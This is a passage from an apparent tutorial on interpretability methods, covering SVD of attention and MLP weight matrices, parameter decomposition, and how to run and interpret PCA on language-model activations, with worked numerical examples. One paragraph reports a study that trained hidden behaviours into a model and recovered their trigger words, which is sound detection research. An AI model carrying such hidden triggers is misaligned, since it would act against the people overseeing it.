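The output singular vectors of an OV matrix or a second MLP matrix are directions in the residual stream, so we can multiply them by the unembedding matrix to score each token, as the logit lens does with activations. A direction promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The input singular vectors of an OV matrix or a first MLP matrix are also directions in the residual stream, and we can read them in the same way.

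For example, the toy OV matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0) has one non-zero singular value, √10, with output direction (0, 1, 1)/√2. If the unembedding vectors of " ice", " snow" and " fire" are (0, 2, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −2), their dot products with this direction are 2.12, 1.41 and −2.12. The head therefore promotes " ice" and " snow" and suppresses " fire" when the input has a positive component along the matching input direction, and a negative component reverses these effects.

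Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this on GPT-2 Medium in 2022. Many of the resulting lists had an obvious theme. In one late attention head, different singular vectors corresponded to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, fire and ice were at opposite ends of a single direction. Millidge and Black judged that 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers were interpretable, while random matrices gave lists with no theme. The first singular vector was usually an exception, because it separated the most common tokens from the least common.

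To measure this more carefully, they spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, the top 40 from the first MLP matrix in each of the 24 layers. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose steadily with depth. Within a matrix, it was highest in the middle of the 40 labelled directions. This peak disappeared when GPT-3 did the labelling, which they called a major inconsistency.

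One reader objected that the singular values might be nearly equal, which would make the individual directions meaningless. Millidge and Black replied that their original plot had been misleading and that the values were reasonably well spaced. Another reader pointed out that SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so if a model stores 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, most of them will be missing. A third compared the results to latent semantic analysis, an old search technique that applies SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document. That technique also finds themes, so a themed list may reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a particular computation in the model.

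The most important objection was that a readable list doesn't show what the direction does. Millidge and Black found that deleting a singular vector mostly affected the logits of related tokens, but that the model's actual output was surprisingly hard to change, apparently because many layers do similar things. The random matrices were also a fairly easy baseline to beat. The comparison with them shows that themes don't come from the unembedding alone, but testing whether singular vectors are more readable than other directions the same head can produce would require comparing them with random directions from the head's own 64-dimensional output subspace.

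More recent evidence suggests that the readout is reliable only near the end of the model. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) added singular directions to the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared the change in the logits with the change predicted from the unembedding. They took the directions from blocks of each matrix rather than the whole matrix. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For MLP directions, the correlation was −0.03 to 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. An early direction with an uninterpretable list may therefore still have a clear function, because later layers can change its effect on the logits.

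Lists of top tokens can also be incomplete, as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out. The paper studies attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and instead writes each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts.

### Information at both ends of the spectrum

Millidge and Black began with the directions that have the largest singular values because those directions have the greatest effect on an average input. A direction with a small singular value can matter just as much if the activations are large along it. For example, an activation component of 20 along a direction with singular value 0.5 produces an output of 10, while a component of 1 along a direction with singular value 2 produces an output of 2.

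Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such cases in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, using the Marchenko–Pastur range as a null model. For every input singular vector of each matrix, they found the largest dot product with the principal directions of that matrix's input activations. In a first MLP matrix from BERT, singular values fell outside the range at both ends, and the corresponding vectors had dot products above 0.5. Random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.1. Vectors whose singular values fell inside the range matched the activations much less well.

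Next, they sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size. They set one group to zero in all the matrices of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Removing the group with the largest singular values raised perplexity the most. For the two types of MLP matrix, however, removing the group with the smallest values raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

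The shape of these matrices may explain why. The smallest singular values of a random square matrix are already close to zero, but those of a random 768 × 3,072 matrix are well above it, as in the 0.55 to 1.66 example. Training can therefore weaken a direction relative to the others by pushing its singular value below the noise range. A small singular value may then reflect something the model has learned, and discarding it as noise would remove that learned adjustment.

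Staats and colleagues also claim that small singular values become vital mainly through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning did not measurably reduce accuracy, but removing them afterward reduced it sharply. However, fine-tuning could have repaired the damage from the earlier removal, so the comparison doesn't show that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning. The Pythia results suggest that they do matter at that stage, because removing them raised perplexity without any fine-tuning. The experiments support looking at both ends of the spectrum, but not the idea that fine-tuning stores its effects at the lower end.

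### Singular directions inside attention heads

Researchers who study circuits usually treat an attention head as a single unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split each one into its singular directions to see how many a task requires. They applied SVD to the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, after adding an extra row or column to each matrix to include the learned constant offsets. Every singular direction received a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it. They then trained the masks to minimise

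KL divergence from the original model's output + λ × (sum of the masks)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours small masks. The weights and the singular vectors stayed fixed.

They used three tasks: completing the John-and-Mary sentence (which Zhang and Nanda also used), producing a number greater than an earlier one, and choosing the correct pronoun for a name.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
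|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater number | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of pruning over 95% of the directions as minimal. This seems fair for pronouns, but less so for the number task, where exact match was only 0.33. Many numbers can be correct in that task, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong, but the masked model usually didn't give the same answer as the original.

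In the OV and MLP matrices, the masked directions still processed activations, but from a corrupted prompt like those used in activation patching. The experiment therefore shows that a few directions carry the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could run on only 9% of its directions.

Head 9.6, which is known to be important for the name task, appeared to do several things at once. Its seventh singular direction was positive for names (3.52 on average) and negative for actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). Its 28th was also high for names, and higher for the first mention of "Kevin" (5.22) than for a later one (2.07). Its first direction, which has the largest singular value, responded to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other token. The top direction was similarly generic in Millidge and Black's lists.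 Ahmad and colleagues based their descriptions of head 9.6's directions on activations, and they acknowledge that the causal role of each direction remains uncertain.

A learned mask could probably find a small useful subset in many bases, not only the singular one. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide a more direct test. They use the SVD of the QK matrix to split an attention score into separate terms:

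score = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Here u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of singular vectors, σ_k is their singular value, and x_i and x_j are the activations at the attending and attended positions. If each feature a head uses lies along one singular vector, only a few terms should be large for any pair of tokens.

In the heads of Pythia-160M that handle the name task, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the attention after subtracting the average score of the other positions. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this concentration. The concentration in these heads therefore depends on the singular basis and isn't simply due to a few large singular values. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values.

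The count of one to four is probably too low to describe everything the head does, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, −4 and 3, the total is 4 and the first term alone exceeds it, even though all three are large. Franco and colleagues also use a better measure, the square of the terms' average absolute value divided by the average of their squares. It equals 1 when all the terms are the same size and 1/n when only one of n terms is non-zero. For 5, −4 and 3 it is 0.96, correctly showing that the terms are not concentrated. The rotation test used this second measure but covered only a selection of heads from a known circuit, and some of those were much less concentrated than others.

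### Singular directions in MLPs

MLPs are harder to split up because there is a nonlinear function between their two matrices. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat each singular pair of an MLP matrix as a detector that responds to an input pattern, joined to an effector that determines the output. They estimate each pair's direct contribution to a prediction. They report that in the GPT-2 family, their method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate network, such as SAEs.

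SVD has the advantage of speed because it requires no training. They also argue that it avoids the approximation errors of a trained substitute. This is true of the matrices, since the singular terms add up to the exact weights, but the terms don't necessarily act independently once their contributions pass through a nonlinearity. Suppose two singular terms of the first MLP matrix contribute 3 and −3 to the same neuron. The neuron receives 0, and GELU outputs 0. If we pass the two contributions through GELU separately, we get 2.996 and −0.004, which add up to 2.992 instead of 0.

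Manvi and Tajreen question whether the SVD of a whole matrix is a good way to find what an MLP writes, and conclude that a single global SVD summarises the weights poorly. They cut each matrix of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of inputs (512 per block by default for the MLP matrices), computed the SVD of each block, and kept the top two directions. Using 16,384 tokens of text, they measured the share of the squared length of the layer's real output that lay along each direction, minus the share for a random direction. For the second MLP matrix in layer 12, this averaged 12.2% for the block directions and 1.5% for directions from the whole matrix.

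This conclusion doesn't follow from the averages. With the default settings, each of these matrices has 18 blocks, which gives 36 directions. The shares of an output's squared length along orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so 36 of them can average at most 1/36, or 2.8%. An average of 1.5% adds up to 54% of the squared length, which is a large share for 36 directions out of 2,304. The directions from blocks can average 12.2% only because they are not orthogonal, so their shares count the same part of the output more than once. Many of them may be close to one direction that is present in nearly every output. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the output each set of 36 directions can reconstruct together.

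### Bilinear MLPs

Another way to deal with the nonlinearity is to design a model whose MLPs are easier to analyse. For each neuron, a bilinear MLP multiplies two dot products instead of applying a GELU, so the activation is (x · w)(x · v). Llama's MLPs also multiply two dot products, but they first pass one of them through a nonlinear function.

Choose any direction in the output of a bilinear MLP. The amount that the layer writes along it is x B xᵀ, where B is a symmetric matrix that we can compute from the weights. Symmetric matrices have orthogonal eigenvectors e_k and real eigenvalues λ_k, so

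x B xᵀ = Σ_k λ_k (x · e_k)²

For a single neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), B has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For x = (3, 4), the formula gives 0.5 × 24.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 12, which matches 3 × 4.

Unlike the SVD of an ordinary MLP matrix, this decomposition describes the whole layer, including its nonlinear part, and its terms add up to the layer's output. However, it only applies to models built this way, and each term is squared, so it has the same value for x and −x. The example also shows a problem shared with SVD, since the neuron multiplies the first coordinate by the second, but the eigenvectors describe this in terms of their sum and difference.

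### Are a matrix's natural parts orthogonal?

SVD always returns orthogonal directions, even when the model's features are not orthogonal. Suppose a matrix implements two rules. The first responds to (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and the second responds to (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). Adding the two gives the matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8).

The largest singular value of this matrix is 1.26, with input direction (2, 1)/√5 and output direction (1, 1)/√2. The second is 0.63, with input direction (1, −2)/√5 and output direction (1, −1)/√2. The first pair blends the two rules and the second contrasts them, so neither pair describes a single rule. SVD would have recovered the rules if their inputs were orthogonal, their outputs were orthogonal, and their strengths differed. If the inputs and outputs were orthogonal but the strengths were equal, the choice of singular vectors would have been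 arbitrary.

Some attention heads may meet these conditions. Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy models of superposition and trained it to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, training aligned the head's top singular vectors with those two features and made both orthogonal to all the other features, which reduced interference. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the same happened for 20 pairs at once, and the pairs the head had to attend to most strongly had the largest singular values.

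They also proved that, with one such pair, the singular vector equals the feature's own direction if the features are evenly spread. In general, it is

C⁻¹x

rescaled to length 1, where x is the feature's direction (written as a column) and C is the sum of the outer products of all the features with themselves. For the nearly parallel features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) from earlier, this formula turns (1, 0) into its detector, (1, −10). The singular vectors of a QK matrix are therefore better understood as detectors than as the directions that represent features. The difference was moderate in a further test. When Franco and colleagues made the features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, using SAE directions as a stand-in for GPT-2's features, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

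These results explain how orthogonal features can arise, but they depend on the task. Each feature in the toy model had a single partner, and in the main experiments the head had at least as many dimensions as there were pairs. When there were more pairs than dimensions, some features had to share singular vectors. Such sharing seems more likely in MLPs, because a model has far fewer MLPs than heads and each MLP must handle many unrelated features.

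### Learning the parts instead

Parameter decomposition learns its parts by training and does not require them to be orthogonal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) presents a version developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Like SVD, this version writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents, but there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

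A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It searches for subcomponents that it can switch off on most inputs. For example, the second rule of the two-rule matrix contributes nothing on the input (0.8, −0.6), because that input is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the rule leaves the output at (0.8, 0). The two singular terms contribute equally to this output, so removing either would change it. The original rules therefore explain this input more simply, with one component instead of two.

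The training works as follows:

1. A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1.
2. The method scales every subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. Important ones stay on, while unimportant ones may be on, off or anything in between.
3. It measures the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the scaled subcomponents. It tries random scalings as well as scalings chosen to do as much damage as possible.
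4. Training reduces this divergence while also pushing the importance values down and keeping the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

Testing damaging scalings keeps subcomponents that cancel each other out from being counted as unimportant. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a neuron and another subtracts 3, switching off both changes nothing, but switching off only one shifts the neuron by 3.

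Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across its 24 matrices, with an average of 205 active for each token. A full SVD of the same matrices would give 18,432 directions. The learned decomposition therefore has fewer parts than the SVD, and its advantage comes from being able to use overlapping directions.

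They also expressed the quality of the reconstruction as the share of the original training compute that would have been enough to reach the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

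The last column shows that the subcomponents the method marks as important perform only as well as a model that had completed 12% of its training, even though the losses look similar. The decomposition is also fragile under deliberate attack. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging scaling, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but this result makes it hard to claim that the "unimportant" parts play no role.

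Parameter decomposition has been compared with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a small number of active features. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. When both methods were trained on the same objective, its lead was no longer consistent, but it generalised better to objectives it hadn't been trained on. The number of parts it found was also more stable. Increasing the number of available subcomponents eightfold left the number in use roughly unchanged, while larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

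In the attention layers, most of the query and key subcomponents had sizeable weights in several heads. Braun and colleagues traced behaviours across heads, including attending to the previous token, which researchers usually attribute to a single head. If larger models commonly spread computations across heads, SVD of one head's QK or OV matrix will often find only part of a computation, even where the features are orthogonal.

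## How to run principal component analysis on activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies SVD to activations, so its directions depend on how the activations vary over a particular set of texts. The singular vectors of a weight matrix, by contrast, describe what a layer can do with any input, including inputs it never receives. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), traces PCA to papers from 1901 and 1933.

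*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses the example of three cameras filming a ball on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame gives six numbers, but the ball only moves along a line. PCA finds that line as a single direction in the six-dimensional space. Researchers hope that a few directions will similarly account for most of the variation in a language model's activations, which might have 768 coordinates. They also have to assume, as Shlens points out, that the directions with the most variance are the interesting ones.

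### The direction of greatest variance

The four activations (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 3) and (10, −3) have mean (10, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). These centred activations form the n rows of a matrix X̄. For any direction v, written as a unit column vector, X̄v lists each centred activation's component along v, called its score on v.

The covariance matrix is

C = X̄ᵀX̄ / (n − 1)

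The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the coordinates. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two coordinates, which is positive if they tend to be above their means together. Here C has rows (0.67, 0) and (0, 6). Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for measuring distances from the sample mean, but doesn't change the components or their shares of the variance.

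The scores on v have variance vᵀCv. To find the v that makes this largest, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, maximise

vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1)

where the second term keeps the length of v at 1. Setting the slope to zero gives Cv = λv, so v must be an eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue λ. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the example it is (0, 1), with a variance of 6 out of a total of 6.67, or 90%. The second component has the greatest variance among the directions orthogonal to the first, and so on.

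(Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal components" for the scores and call the entries of the directions "loadings". Interpretability papers usually mean the directions.)

### The best reconstruction

PCA also answers a different question. Suppose we may keep only one number per activation, its score on v, and have to rebuild the centred activation x as (x·v)v. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖x‖² = (x·v)² + ‖x − (x·v)v‖²

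When we sum over all the activations, the first term on the right becomes the variance of the scores times n − 1, and the second becomes the squared error of the reconstruction. The left side doesn't depend on v, so the direction that makes the variance largest also makes the error smallest. In the example, the squared lengths add up to 20. Keeping (0, 1) leaves an error of 2, keeping (1, 0) leaves 18, and keeping the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 leaves 10.

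This is the low-rank approximation problem that SVD solves. If X̄ = UΣVᵀ, then

C = V (Σ² / (n − 1)) Vᵀ

so the principal components are the right singular vectors of the centred data matrix, and the variance along each is σ²/(n − 1). The singular values here are √18 and √2, which give variances of 18/3 = 6 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67. With activations stored as columns, the components would be the left singular vectors.

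### What happens without centring

Software that computes a covariance matrix usually subtracts the mean automatically, but an SVD function doesn't. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, warn that people often forget this step. The two matrices are related by

XᵀX = X̄ᵀX̄ + n x̄ᵀx̄

where X is the uncentred data and x̄ is the mean, as a row. For the four activations, XᵀX has rows (402, 0) and (0, 18). Uncentred SVD therefore returns (1, 0), the direction of the mean, as its first singular vector, with 96% of the squared length. Of the 402, the mean contributes 400 and the variation among the activations only 2.

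A common shortcut is to skip centring and discard the first singular vector. That works here because the second singular vector is (0, 1), the true first principal component. But if we add 10 to the second coordinate of every point, the mean becomes (10, 10) and the uncentred singular vectors become roughly (0.70, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.70). The second is then about 45 degrees from the true first component.

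Kim and You prove that the first uncentred vector must lie close to the mean's direction when the mean is long enough. They add that this becomes more likely as n grows, which is misleading because their condition divides a difference of squared singular values by n, and those squared values also grow in proportion to n. The result depends on the length of the mean relative to the spread of the data, which more data won't change.

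### The procedure

1. **Choose the prompts, the layer and the token positions.** Set some whole prompts aside for the last step.
2. **Run the model** and save one activation per row.
3. **Drop or flag outlier tokens.** Compute the length of every activation and look at the longest ones.
4. **Centre** by subtracting the mean row. Save the mean.
5. **Decide whether to normalise** the activations, which has to happen before centring if it means rescaling each one to length 1.
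6. **Decompose.** For a few thousand rows, apply SVD to X̄. For millions, keep running totals of the activations and of XᵀX, then subtract n x̄ᵀx̄, so that only a 768 × 768 matrix has to stay in memory.
7. **Inspect the spectrum**, meaning the list of variances from largest to smallest.
8. **Project the held-out activations**, using the saved mean and components: score = (x − x̄)v.

The third step matters because of the first token in a text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that GPT-2 Small's activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as the others at most layers. If one activation in every 100 is ten times as long as the rest, and these long activations all point the same way, they produce about half the total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that dropping the first position cut the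 first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Checking the lengths of activations is therefore safer than assuming that the first token is the only outlier.

Held-out data is necessary because PCA picks the directions in which the sample happens to vary most. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) notes that with few samples, the covariance matrix overestimates the large variances and underestimates the small ones. In the Marchenko–Pastur example with four samples per dimension, the largest measured variance was 2.25 times the true one. Held-out samples would have close to the true variance along the same direction, which would reveal the overestimate.

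### Which activations to use

You can take activations from only the last token of each prompt or from every token. The last token gives one row per prompt and suits studies of what the model is about to output. Using every token gives many more rows, but longer texts count for more, and much of the variance may reflect word identity or position. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so 5,000 rows from 100 texts of 50 tokens each contain less information than 5,000 rows from separate texts.

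You can combine activations from several layers by concatenating or stacking them. With 1,000 prompts and the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, concatenating gives a 1,000 × 9,216 matrix in which each row is one prompt's activations across all layers. Stacking gives a 12,000 × 768 matrix in which each row is one prompt's activations at one layer. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as concatenation, but its formula stacks the layers.

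Liu and colleagues subtract one mean from all the rows, so differences between layers count as variance. In their plots of three Llama models, the points form smooth curves ordered by depth. We should expect some ordering because each layer adds to the previous layer's result. Subtracting each layer's own mean would remove the average drift and leave the differences between prompts.

Pooling also affects claims about how many dimensions a model uses. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled all tokens and all layers of six models and found that 30 components held 40–90% of the variance, although the activations had thousands of dimensions. Some of that variance may lie between layers, so a single layer may not be equally compact.

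Averaging the activations in each class removes variation within the class. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted each of 100 concepts at each of ten positions in a prompt and averaged the final-token activations over 30 repetitions. It then ran a separate PCA at each layer on these 1,000 averages and one from unmodified runs. Averaging makes patterns easier to see but can also make groups look more separate than they are. If individual activations have a standard deviation of 2 and two groups' means are 1 apart, the groups overlap heavily, but averages of 30 activations have a standard deviation of only 0.37 and overlap much less.

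Running PCA on only a few class averages also guarantees a high explained variance. After centring, n points span at most n − 1 dimensions, so two components always explain 100% of the variance among three averages.

**Differences between paired prompts.** Subtracting the activation for an English sentence from the one for its French translation cancels much of what the two have in common. Centring these differences can be a mistake because it removes their mean. If the four activations from the worked example were such differences, their mean, (10, 0), would be the average effect of switching to French, which is probably what the researcher wants. Centred PCA would instead return (0, 1), the direction in which the differences vary most. In this case the mean itself or an uncentred SVD is the better choice.

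### Whether to normalise

Rescaling every activation to length 1 removes differences in length but keeps differences in direction. The rescaled activations are closer to what the next block receives, because the model also normalises that block's input. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used PCA without rescaling, then measured how strongly the first component correlated with activation length at one layer and repeated the PCA on rescaled activations. Both checks take little compute. If a component disappears after rescaling, it probably reflected length.

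Standardising divides each *coordinate* by its standard deviation. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend it when the variables have different units, such as centimetres and kilograms. Coordinates of the residual stream have no such units. Standardising the four example activations gives both coordinates a variance of 1, so each component explains 50% and the choice of directions becomes arbitrary. If we first rotate the same activations by 45 degrees, the two coordinates already have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8. Standardising then scales both coordinates equally, so the first component still explains 90%. Rotating the residual stream makes no difference to what the model computes, so the results of an analysis shouldn't depend on the rotation.

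**Whitening** goes further and equalises the variance along every principal component. It replaces each score with

(x − x̄)v_k / √λ_k

Whitening turns the centred activations (1, 0) and (0, 3) into (1.22, 0) and (0, 1.22), which are equally far from the centre. This is useful for comparisons that a few large directions would otherwise dominate, but it discards the variances that PCA was meant to find. It also magnifies noise, because it multiplies a component with a variance of 0.01 by 10. A component with zero variance can't be whitened.

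One remedy is to whiten only the leading components. Another is shrinkage, which replaces the covariance matrix C with γI + (1 − γ)C, where I is the identity matrix. With γ = 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.109 and the multiplier falls from 10 to about 3. Delisle and Tan cite a study in which whitening the activations before training SAEs made the SAEs better for probing but worse at reconstruction.

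### How many components to keep

The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A plot uses two or three components, however much variance they explain. For preprocessing, de Bodt and colleagues give 10 to 100 components as the usual range. If researchers want to draw a conclusion about the model from the number of components, they need a rule for choosing it.

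The simplest way to choose how many components to keep is to set a cutoff, such as 70% of the variance, and keep the fewest components that together explain at least that much. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common but subjective choice. A fixed cutoff is more useful for comparisons, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses one to track how many dimensions a model's activations occupy during training.

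The participation ratio needs no cutoff:

(Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

The participation ratio equals D when D components have equal variance and the rest have none. For variances of 6 and 0.67, it is 1.22. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank, because a weak component counts for less than a strong one. But it isn't the number of components to keep. If one component explains half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the ratio is about 4, yet the top four components explain barely more variance than the first alone. The estimate also depends on sample size. Pure noise in 768 dimensions has a true participation ratio of 768, but a sample of 100 activations would give about 88.

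Liu and colleagues instead estimated the data's intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. They got 2.98 and kept three components. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along a surface. If the surface is curved, PCA may need more components than that. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two components.

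**Parallel analysis** compares the spectrum with that of shuffled data. Horn proposed the idea in 1965, and *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes the version now in wide use. It shuffles each column of the data matrix separately, which keeps every coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the steps:

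1. Centre the data and make 19 shuffled copies.
2. Compute the singular values of the real data and of every copy.
3. Keep the first component if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of all 19 copies.
4. Continue with the second, third and so on, and stop at the first failure.

With 19 shuffled copies, the real data would rank first out of 20 by chance 5% of the time. Other versions compare each singular value with the median or 95th percentile of the singular values from the shuffled copies.

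The rules can disagree widely. Suppose the first three of 23 components explain 50%, 20% and 10% of the variance, and the other 20 explain 1% each. If the coordinates have equal variances and there are many samples, each component of the shuffled data explains about 1/23 of the variance, or 4.3%.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| 70% of the variance | 2 components |
| 95% of the variance | 18 components |
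| Participation ratio | 3.3 |
| Parallel analysis | 3 components |

Parallel analysis gives the most sensible answer here, but a very large component can hide smaller ones. If the first component explained 90% of the variance, the second 3% and the other 21 a third of a percent each, the second would be nine times as large as each of the remaining ones but still fall below the 4.3% threshold. *Deterministic parallel analysis* calls this shadowing. Removing the first component and shuffling again fixes the problem by lowering the threshold to about 0.4%. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) warns that existing versions of parallel analysis are sensitive to large signals, so outlier tokens should be removed before the test.

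Parallel analysis only detects correlations between coordinates, so it misses a component that lies along a single coordinate. A large dataset with the same covariance matrix as the four example activations would fail the test, even though its first component explains 90% of the variance. The same dataset would pass after a 45-degree rotation. Repeating the test on randomly rotated activations shows whether the result depends on the axes. When every token is a row, shuffling also removes the similarity between tokens from the same text, which makes the test too easy to pass. Using one token per text avoids this.

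### Giving a component a meaning

In some fields, a component's entries are enough to interpret it. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All the entries of the first component have the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second contrasts length with height and width, so it represents shape. In GPT-2 Small, a component's 768 entries don't correspond to named measurements like these, so researchers have to interpret it in other ways.

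**Extreme examples.** The usual way to interpret a component is to sort texts by their scores on it and read those at both ends. Both ends are necessary because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Texts from the middle also help show whether the property changes gradually or is either present or absent. However, the sample may contain no texts that activate the direction strongly, or the ones that do may activate it for an incidental reason.

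**Projection onto the vocabulary.** Multiplying a component by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of tokens, as it does for the singular vectors of a weight matrix. In both cases, the list is less reliable in early layers. PCA centres the data, so the top and bottom tokens describe departures from the average activation.

A newer approach is to train a language model to write text that activates a given direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to interpret. They first trained the copy on examples that paired a direction, inserted into its activations, with matching text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the copy for text whose activations in the original model had a high cosine similarity with the direction.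 Anyone can check the generated text by running it through the original model, which isn't possible with a verbal description of the direction.

The method was tested on steering vectors for 334 known concepts. Another language model was given eight texts and had to choose the right concept from ten.

| Source of the texts | Correct concept |
|---|---|
| Model trained to activate the direction | 95.8% |
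| Model trained to describe activations in words | 92.8% |
| Summary of the J-lens's top tokens | 85.3% |
| Search through 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% |

The generated texts are less varied than real ones. Descriptions of SAE features based on generated texts matched only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web text. About 11% of SAE features also did not activate in any of eight attempts. This failure rate was 29% for features related to lists and tables, but 0.1% for those related to topics. A researcher who relied on generated text alone might give a component too narrow a label, or miss one that tracks formatting.

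The main tests cover steering vectors, SAE features and directions from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method works on principal components. One likely difficulty is that a component's sign is arbitrary. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into the model and then tried to recover their trigger words. When they used the better sign of each direction, 69% of the texts named the trigger, but only 35% did when they pooled both signs. Someone labelling a component doesn't know in advance which sign is better, or whether both signs have a meaning.

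Researchers can test a label from any of these methods on new prompts. If a component seems to represent formality, for example, they can write pairs of sentences that differ only in formality and check whether the sentences' scores on the component differ as expected. They can then add the component to the activations, or remove it, to test whether the model uses it.

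## What principal components have revealed in language models

A plot of the first two principal components can show that activations fall into groups or along a curve, but the model may not use this structure. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 10 for French text and −10 for English, and every later layer takes its input only from the other coordinates. The first component would separate the languages perfectly, yet removing it would leave the output unchanged (ignoring normalisation). An intervention can show whether the output depends on a component, but it may still be unclear what the model computes with it.

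### True and false statements

In an early example, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses PCA to plot language model activations, with one row of the data matrix for each statement. True and false statements separate along the leading components. The separation is easiest to see when the statements share a template, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", because little else varies.

The component in the plots could track how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true, because false statements are also less likely to appear in ordinary text. The paper adds probes and causal experiments, and concludes that sufficiently large language models represent truth linearly. The claim that models use this structure depends on the causal experiments, since the plots are evidence only that it is present.

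### Personas and the Assistant Axis

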